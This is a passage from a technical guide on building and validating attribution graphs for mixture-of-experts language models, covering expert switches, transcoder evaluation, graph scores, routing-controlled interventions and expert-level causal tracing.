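On Qwen, the correction reduces the five-step errors from roughly half the size of the effects being predicted to less than a quarter. The result for Gemma on HLE is the weakest, with an average advantage of 0.0146 and a standard error of 0.0094.

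Both parts of the predictor contribute to its accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the natural response $S_{\text{natural}}$ alone had an error of 0.0317 for Qwen and 0.0873 for Gemma, in each case lower than the five-step method's error but higher than the full predictor's.

The better estimates also changed which interventions looked important. For 24 of the questions, each method predicted which five of 32 combinations of replaced experts would be most influential. For Qwen, the corrected predictor identified 79.2% of the true top five, and the five-step method identified 63.3%. For Gemma, the figures were 83.3% and 78.3%, a gain about as large as its standard error.

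The evidence covers a narrow setting. Xu and colleagues edited only three layers in the second half of each model, and only at the last token, so no effect could travel through attention to another position. They replaced whole experts, and nobody appears to have tested the method on removing a transcoder feature. The results also depend heavily on numerical precision. The main results use 32-bit arithmetic, but in earlier measurements with the 16-bit format BF16, the correction reduced the MMLU-Pro error by only about 6% for Qwen and 14% for Gemma.

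The predictor is also slower than running the experiment, so for now it is better to measure the effect of a particular intervention directly. Running the edited model on all 32 combinations took about two seconds per question, while preparing the predictor and computing the second-order estimates took 112 seconds for Qwen and 80 for Gemma.

### The fixed-selection control

The strongest evidence that switches cause the error comes from a control on the same 24 questions. Xu and colleagues reran the real models with the same replacements but kept the original experts selected in the other layers. Everything else, including the gate weights, could still change.

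| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step error, natural routing | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Five-step error, later selections fixed | 0.000249 | 0.001385 |
| Mean effect, natural routing | 0.1078 | 0.4007 |
| Mean effect, later selections fixed | 0.0983 | 0.3718 |
| Mean effect retained | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Mean difference between natural and fixed effect | 0.0583 | 0.1233 |

With the expert selections fixed, the error nearly vanished on every question, even though the interventions still had substantial effects. Derivatives therefore approximate the rest of the model well, including changes in gate weights. When experts can switch, computing derivatives at more steps barely reduces the error. On eight combinations per question, going from five steps to twenty left Qwen's error at 0.0569 and lowered Gemma's only from 0.1152 to 0.1134.

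The 91.2% compares average effect sizes and ignores signs, so it can't be read as the share of an effect that bypasses routing, with the other 8.8% passing through it. Suppose one intervention has an effect of +0.3 with natural routing and +0.1 with the selections fixed, while another has effects of −0.1 and −0.3. The mean size is 0.2 in both conditions, so the mean effect retained is 100%, even though switching experts changed each effect by 0.2. The last row of the table shows that something like this happened in the real models. Fixing the selections changed the typical effect by 54% of the mean effect for Qwen and 31% for Gemma.

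Even for a single intervention, the share of the effect attributed to the switch would depend on the order of the steps. In the toy layer, the switch accounts for 1.150 of B's effect if B is removed first. If expert 3 replaces expert 2 while B is still active, the target falls by the full 1.658, and removing B afterwards changes nothing.

At least one later layer also changed its experts in 91.5% of the combinations for Qwen and 83.5% for Gemma. On average, 3.2 layers changed in Qwen and 2.3 in Gemma. Replacing an expert is a fairly large intervention, so these rates may not apply to removing one feature.

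### When a switch has a large effect

Crossing a boundary matters only if the new expert's output is different and later layers use the difference. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* measured this on verified solutions to maths problems. For each token, the researchers sampled 32 alternative sets of experts at one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ran the rest of the model with each set. They then grouped tokens by the average probability of the actual next token across these alternatives.

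At the last layer, that average was above 90% for 79% of tokens, and on these the best alternative raised the probability by only 0.2 percentage points. On the 7% of tokens where the average was 50% or less, the best alternative raised it from 40.2% to 60.6%. These gains overstate the effect of a typical switch because they come from the best of 32 alternatives. Probabilities close to 100% also barely change when logits do, so a graph that explains logits could still differ noticeably on the confident tokens.

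A shared expert may reduce the effect of a switch. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared matched models of about 500 million parameters, trained with and without shared experts. When experts were sampled from the router's probabilities, the layer output varied about ten times less in the model with shared experts. The paper's measure divides this variation by the size of the whole output, so a large shared expert lowers it even if each switch changes the residual stream as much as before. But random routing in the early and middle layers also hurt predictions much less in the model with shared experts, which suggests that the effect of a switch is really smaller. This doesn't justify ignoring switches, since Gemma 4 has a shared expert in every layer.

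### Adding switches to an attribution graph

An attribution graph could represent a possible change of expert with a switch node, a warning about small margins, or a second graph that uses different experts. No published attribution graph appears to use any of these proposals.

A switch node would represent one exchange of experts, such as "expert 3 replaces expert 2". It would have the same incoming edges as the selection margin, and its outgoing value would be the measured difference between the natural and the fixed effect. In the toy layer, the node for removing B would have the value −1.150, which is specific to that intervention. No switch took place in the original run, so the sum that gives 2.269 must exclude this node.

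Dividing the credit for one switch among several features is harder. If B's activation falls to 0.85 and A's rises to 2.3, expert 3 replaces expert 2, although neither change would do this alone. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends integrated gradients to functions with jumps, but its solution requires each boundary to depend on a single input, like a threshold in a decision tree. The boundary here, $x_2 = 0.4x_1$, depends on two inputs. Merrill and colleagues point out that for slanted boundaries like this, different smooth approximations to the same jump divide the credit differently. The builder could divide it in proportion to each feature's effect on the margin, but that rule is a convention.

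The combined effect of several switch nodes would not simply be the sum of their values either. Xu and colleagues tried predicting the effects of combinations by adding the measured effects of single replacements. This found only 69.2% of the true top five for Qwen and 76.7% for Gemma, less than their own predictor found without those measurements.

A warning about small margins would take much less compute, because the original run already provides the scores. If every score moves by less than half the gap between the last selected expert and the first unselected one, the selection cannot change. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a similar condition to check whether errors in predicted scores would alter routing. The builder can also test a particular feature by subtracting its edges from the scores and ranking the experts again.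 This test flags B. In a real model it could miss some changes in selection, because removing a feature also changes other features and the normalisation.

Zhang and Wang offer a precedent for such warnings. They divide the size of the curvature term by that of the gradient estimate, flag components with a high ratio, and correct only those. Their ratio can't replace a margin test, however, because for B it is 0.63 regardless of expert 3's output.

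Small margins should be fairly rare at any one router. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of a margin below a small threshold is at most proportional to the threshold. But a ten-token prompt in a 40-layer model involves 400 routing decisions, so a threshold that flags 1% of them would produce about four warnings. To rank these warnings, the builder can run the unselected expert and estimate the jump as the gate weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs, projected onto the target's input direction.

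A second graph would give the most detail. The builder forces the alternative selection, records the new gate weights and builds another graph with frozen routing. When experts 1 and 3 are selected in the toy layer, A contributes 1.537 through expert 1 and −0.926 through expert 3, and B contributes nothing. The edges add up to 0.611, so this graph is complete too. Unlike a switch node, it also shows that expert 3's negative contribution comes from A.

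Each alternative selection needs its own graph, and a layer that runs 8 of 256 experts has 1,984 possible single exchanges. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that a random drift in the input almost surely first crosses a boundary where just two experts tie, so it is sensible to start by exchanging the lowest-scoring selected expert for the highest-scoring unselected one. But removing a feature moves the input in a specific direction, not at random, and may cross several boundaries. Whoever builds the graph must also decide whether to recompute the selection of experts in later layers. Recomputing it may leave the two graphs with different experts in several layers, which makes them harder to compare, while keeping it fixed gives a combination of experts that the model might never use.

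## Testing the replacement model and the graph

The edges of an attribution graph add up correctly even when its transcoders are poor, so checking the sum is no evidence of quality. Better evidence comes from testing individual layers, then the whole replacement model, then the graph, and finally the original model under intervention. This order saves work because a badly reproduced layer causes failures in every later test.

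### Reconstruction and predictions

The test that takes the least compute is to measure the fraction of variance unexplained on text held out from training. The largest cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer research model, with 88 active features per token, and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235. The per-expert transcoders that Bistras and Johnson trained on Gemma 4 left about 57% of the variance unexplained. Even when the figure is low, the missing part can still matter, because the measure counts error equally in every direction of the output, whether or not later layers use that direction.

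The next test puts the transcoders into the model and compares its predictions with the original's. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the replacement model give to token $v$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. KL also detects changes that leave the most likely token in place. If the original divides its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens and the replacement divides it equally, the KL is 0.37, although the first token still has no rival above it. Replacing one layer at a time shows which layers do damage on their own, and replacing all of them shows how the errors compound.

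Reconstruction and KL can rank methods differently, as with the pruned neurons of Gemma 3 4B, whose trained linear correction gave them a lower KL than transcoders despite worse reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied this correction to the pruned output $y$:

$$\hat y = W_{recon}\,y + b$$

The map started as the identity and trained for 10,000 steps. Adding a linear bypass from the layer's input improved reconstruction without improving KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn reduces reconstruction error but does not affect the model's behaviour.

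The comparison may favour neurons, however, because the map's training loss included KL, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not describe giving the transcoders the same extra training. Fine-tuning both would make the comparison fairer. A low KL is also weak evidence that the graph's nodes are the right ones, since a correction can repair the predictions without changing which neurons the graph contains.

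Comparing the transcoder's local slopes with the MLP's is a closer test of what the edges measure. The number of active features limits the rank of a transcoder's slope, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also computed the highest similarity any map of the same rank could reach.

For an MoE layer, a whole-layer transcoder has to reproduce the full slope, including the response of the gate weights, while per-expert transcoders should match the slope with those weights frozen. In the toy layer, the target's slope with respect to $x_1$ is 0.534 when the gate weights respond to the input and 0.731 when they are frozen, so a perfect transcoder would look inaccurate if compared with the wrong slope.

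### Errors that averages hide in a routed layer

The checks in this part are based on how a routed layer works rather than on an established benchmark, so they have no standard pass mark.

Reconstruction error should be broken down by expert, because a failure in a rarely used expert barely changes the layer average. Suppose that eight experts run per token and their transcoders leave 20% of the variance unexplained, with one exception. That expert runs on only 0.1% of tokens, and its transcoder always outputs the expert's mean output, so it explains none of the variance. If all experts have similar output variance and gate weights, the layer average rises only from 20% to 20.01%. But on a prompt that uses this expert, its error node could dominate the layer.

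The builder should also sort each expert's tokens by gate weight. The training loss is weighted by the gate, so large errors are most likely on tokens where the expert was barely selected.

Comparing the errors of single experts with the error of their sum reveals a different problem. With $\epsilon_i$ for expert $i$'s error,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i g_i\,\epsilon_i\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i g_i^2\,\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} g_i g_j\,\epsilon_i\cdot\epsilon_j$$

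If the left side is much smaller than the first sum on the right, the experts' errors cancel, which is the risk of training the transcoders together on the layer's output.

To measure how well the replacement model's expert selections agree with the original model's, the builder has to run the replacement model without error terms. With error terms and no intervention, every router receives its original input, so the selections agree by construction. In the run without error terms, the builder records which experts the routers select at each later layer and counts how many of the original ones remain. In a model that selects 8 of 256 experts, two random selections share 0.25 experts on average, so even a moderate overlap is far above chance. With whole-layer transcoders, the builder can apply the original router to the replacement model's residual stream and record which experts it would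 have selected.

Exact agreement is a strict standard, because if each of 40 layers kept its original selection with 95% probability, independently of the others, only 13% of tokens would keep it in every layer. It therefore helps to report how much of the original gate weight belongs to experts that remain selected, since losing an expert with a weight of 0.03 usually matters less than losing one with a weight of 0.4.

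With per-expert transcoders, making the replacement model use the experts that the original model selected helps locate the cause of a high KL. If KL drops sharply, changed selections caused much of the divergence. If it hardly moves, the transcoders' outputs are the more likely cause.

The builder should also group tokens by selection margin and measure reconstruction error in each group. A continuous whole-layer transcoder cannot reproduce the jump in the layer's output when the selected experts change, so its error should rise where margins are small. Tokens with small margins may also differ in other ways, such as having more evenly spread gate weights, so the comparison should use tokens with similar gate weights.

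A more direct test that avoids that difficulty is to take a token with a small margin, move its input just far enough for one expert to replace another, and compare the change in the layer's output with the change in the transcoder's. A ReLU transcoder's output will hardly change over such a small step. For per-expert transcoders, the corresponding test is to run the highest-scoring unselected expert and check how well its transcoder predicts its output.

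### Replacement and completeness scores

A finished graph has two summary scores, both from Ameisen and colleagues. To compute them, take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total entering each target, so that the inputs of every node sum to one:

$$M_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|A_{s'\to t}|}, \qquad B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

An entry of $M$ is the share of a target's input that comes directly from one source. An entry of $B$ is the total strength of all paths of any length between two nodes.

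The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's token embeddings rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. It does not measure whether edges add up, which is a separate sense of "completeness".

Suppose that a logit gets 50% of its input from a feature, 30% from an embedding and 20% from an error node, and that the feature gets 60% from an embedding and 40% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60. The completeness score weights the logit by 1 and the feature by 0.5, which gives (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.73. Completeness gives partial credit for a path that starts at an error node but then passes through features. The two scores can differ widely in practice. On the prompt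 "Examiner interviews are available via", a graph with per-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37. With cross-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give reference values for nine sets of transcoders on dense models. They built up to 200 graphs for each set, from prompts of 8 to 20 tokens.

| Dense model | Median replacement score |
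|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.40 |

An MoE graph with a score of 0.5 would therefore be about as complete as those for the larger dense models, provided the number of active features is similar. Adding nodes raises the score, and a graph with every neuron scores 1.0 because it needs no error nodes. Pruning lowers both scores because the pruned nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

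Routed layers also complicate comparison with dense models, because the error share depends on whether experts have separate error nodes. If two experts' errors contribute +3 and −2 to a target and the layer's features contribute 9, a single error node for the layer has an edge of 1, or 10% of the total. Separate error nodes have edges of 3 and −2, which make up 36% of the total in absolute value. Separate nodes help locate the fault, but the builder should merge them before comparing a score with the dense models'. Nodes for the transcoders' biases are neither explanation nor error, so the simplest rule is to leave them out.

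The score does not measure anything about the router. The toy graph with frozen routing has no errors and scores 1.0, but it predicts the wrong effect for removing either feature.

For MoE graphs, it also helps to report separately how much of each layer's influence comes from error nodes, the shared expert and the routed experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski published the split between shared and routed experts for Gemma 4. Given the layer's structure, a natural extension is to add the error nodes for each expert. If a layer's routed influence comes mainly from error nodes, the graph can't support claims about what that layer's routed experts did.

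### Interventions under three routing rules

An intervention test changes a feature in the original model and compares the result with the graph's prediction. To multiply a feature's activation by $m$, the experimenter multiplies the feature's contribution by $(m-1)$ and adds the result to the real layer's output. If the feature belongs to a routed expert, its contribution includes the gate weight. The rest of the layer's output stays the same, so this step doesn't introduce the transcoder's errors.

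When attention, normalisation and routing are all frozen, the edge formula gives the direct effect on a later feature's pre-activation, so confirming that effect tests little more than the code. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the subsequent effects are the informative part. If A excites B and B excites C in the graph, suppressing A should also weaken C.

Their results on the dense 18-layer model give a realistic idea of how much agreement to expect. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first from the model. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. In an MoE model, each of those layers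 also has a router. Recording the layer where the replacement model's prediction first fails and the layer where the selection of experts first changes shows whether the two coincide.

The experimenter should run each intervention under three conditions (frozen routing, fixed selection and natural routing) and hold attention and normalisation constant in all three. Otherwise a change in attention could be mistaken for an effect of routing. A final run can allow attention, normalisation and routing all to change.

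| Frozen routing | Fixed selection | Natural routing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the graph | Matches | Matches | Routing has little net effect on this result |
| Matches the graph | Differs | Same as fixed selection | Gate weights matter, expert switches do not |
| Matches the graph | Matches | Differs | A switch of experts changes the result |
| Matches the graph | Differs | Differs from both | Gate weights and a switch both matter |
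| Differs from the graph | Any result | Any result | The nodes are inaccurate or the intervention is too large |

In the toy layer, removing A shows the effect of gate weights alone, while removing B shows the combined effect of gate weights and a switch. If a prediction fails under frozen routing but matches under natural routing, two errors have probably cancelled, so the match doesn't confirm the graph. Xu and colleagues published a control that uses part of this procedure. They compared natural routing with fixed selection in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, but they replaced whole experts instead of changing features.

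The size of the intervention matters more in an MoE model than in a dense one. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed noticeably, probably because the features captured only part of the mechanism. In an MoE model, such a large change can make the router select experts unrelated to the feature's ordinary role. It is safer to start with a small reduction in the feature's value and note the size at which the selected experts first change.

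Two controls help with interpretation. Rerunning the model without any intervention shows how often rounding alone changes a selection. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how many selections any disturbance of that size would change. If the random vector changes as many as the feature does, the changes aren't specific to the feature.

The way an intervention is done can also hide an effect of routing. With cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values across the range of layers they patch. In an MoE model, this would prevent the routers in that range from influencing the result, so the range should end before the layer whose routing is being tested.

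Features sometimes need testing in groups. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 87 transcoder features involved in addition in layer 18 of the dense Llama 3.1 8B. Removing only the 63 that closely matched known addition neurons reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, about 45 points lower than removing the 63 alone. This suggests that the 24 can contribute once the main features are gone, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. Finding no effect from removing a single feature or expert is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

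### Expert-aware causal tracing

Some claims about experts can be tested without a transcoder. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) damaged a model's recall of a fact, then measured how much recall returned when they restored one expert's contribution.

They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the difference between the logits of the true answer, "Virginia", and a false one, "Milan". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered this difference by about 5.7 on average in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They then replaced one MoE layer's output in the noisy run with its output from the run without noise, at the last token only. Layer 44 had the largest effect on 128 facts, and they tested it on 128 others, where it raised the difference by 0.90, compared with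 0.59 for the next-best layer.

To isolate an expert, Lu and colleagues took its gate-weighted output in the undamaged run, subtracted its output in the damaged run, and added the difference to the layer's output. They did not let the router choose a replacement or rescale the other weights. Expert 69 stood out among those that ran on at least half of the first 128 facts.

| Restored at layer 44 | Facts | Change in logit difference |
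|---|---|---|
| Whole layer output | 128 | +0.901 |
| Expert 69 | 128 | +0.463 |
| Expert 69, with the contribution from a different fact | 128 | −0.032 |
| Expert 69, where it ran in the undamaged run | 116 | +0.513 |
| Selected expert with the closest gate weight | 116 | +0.054 |
| Expert 69, scaled to equal length | 116 | +0.239 |
| Closest-weight expert, scaled to equal length | 116 | +0.051 |

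In the controls, a contribution from a different fact doesn't help, so the effect depends on the fact in question. Expert 69 also does better than the expert with the closest gate weight when both vectors have the same length, so its effect isn't due only to a large gate weight or a long vector.

However, the effect was modest. Restoring the whole layer repaired about 16% of the damage, and expert 69 accounted for about half of that. The true answer never became the model's most likely next token. Expert 69 was the most helpful of the selected experts on 53 of the 115 facts where Lu and colleagues could rank them. It helped much more with some relations than others, raising the difference by 1.24 for the administrative location of a place and by 0.02 for genre, although these averages cover only six and seven facts. Requiring an expert to run on half of the facts also excludes experts that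 specialize in a few of them.

Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of eight experts, gave a different result. Restoring the chosen expert in layer 19 raised the difference by only 0.10, less than restoring the other selected expert did. Restoring both raised it by 0.46, which was 0.30 more than restoring random pairs did. Random pairs are a weak baseline, because many include an expert that ran in neither the undamaged nor the damaged run, and restoring such an expert changes nothing. Compared with other pairs of experts that had run at least once, the advantage was 0.18, measured on 70 facts.

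One could check an attribution graph this way by adding up each expert's influence on the same logit difference and comparing the resulting ranking with the ranking by measured effect. An expert that restores much of the fact but hardly appears in the graph would suggest that the graph is missing something. The influences and measured effects need not match in size, because restoration depends on how the two runs differ, while the graph describes only the undamaged run.

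The restored vector also mixes changes in content with changes in gate weight. With $c$ for the undamaged run and $n$ for the noised one, it splits into two parts that an experimenter could restore separately:

$$g^cE^c - g^nE^n = g^n(E^c-E^n) + (g^c-g^n)E^c$$

If restoring the second part produces most of the effect, then noise disrupted recall of the fact mainly by changing the expert's weight, and a graph with frozen routing would not explain why that weight was high. Lu and colleagues did not test the two parts separately. Their method also does not show what happens at the subject tokens or which experts the router would choose if one were removed.

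### Finding the cause of a failed test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low reconstruction error but high KL | Later layers depend on the missing part, or errors compound | Replace one layer at a time |
| KL falls sharply when the original selections are replayed | Transcoder errors make later routers choose other experts | Find the first layer where selections differ and inspect the layers before it |
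| One expert has a much larger error than the rest | Too little training data or many dead features | Count dead features on that expert's own tokens |
| Error rises at small selection margins | A whole-layer transcoder smooths over the switch | Step across the border and compare the two jumps |
| Each expert looks inaccurate but their sum looks accurate | The transcoders compensate for one another | Retrain each on its own expert's output |
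| Low replacement score | Large error nodes in a few layers or experts | Rank error nodes by influence, before pruning |
| Routed experts have almost no influence in a layer | Pruning, the treatment of gate weights, or a truly small role | Replace the routed output with its average and measure KL |
| Predictions fail even with frozen routing | Inaccurate nodes, features crossing their thresholds, or a bug | Use a smaller intervention and compare layer by layer |
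| Predictions hold with frozen routing but fail with fixed selection | Gate weights respond to the feature | Trace the router scores |
| Predictions hold with fixed selection but fail with natural routing | A different expert runs | Force the new selection and build a second graph |
| An expert restores a fact but is missing from the graph | Pruning removed it, or its error node holds the effect | Look for the expert in the unpruned graph |
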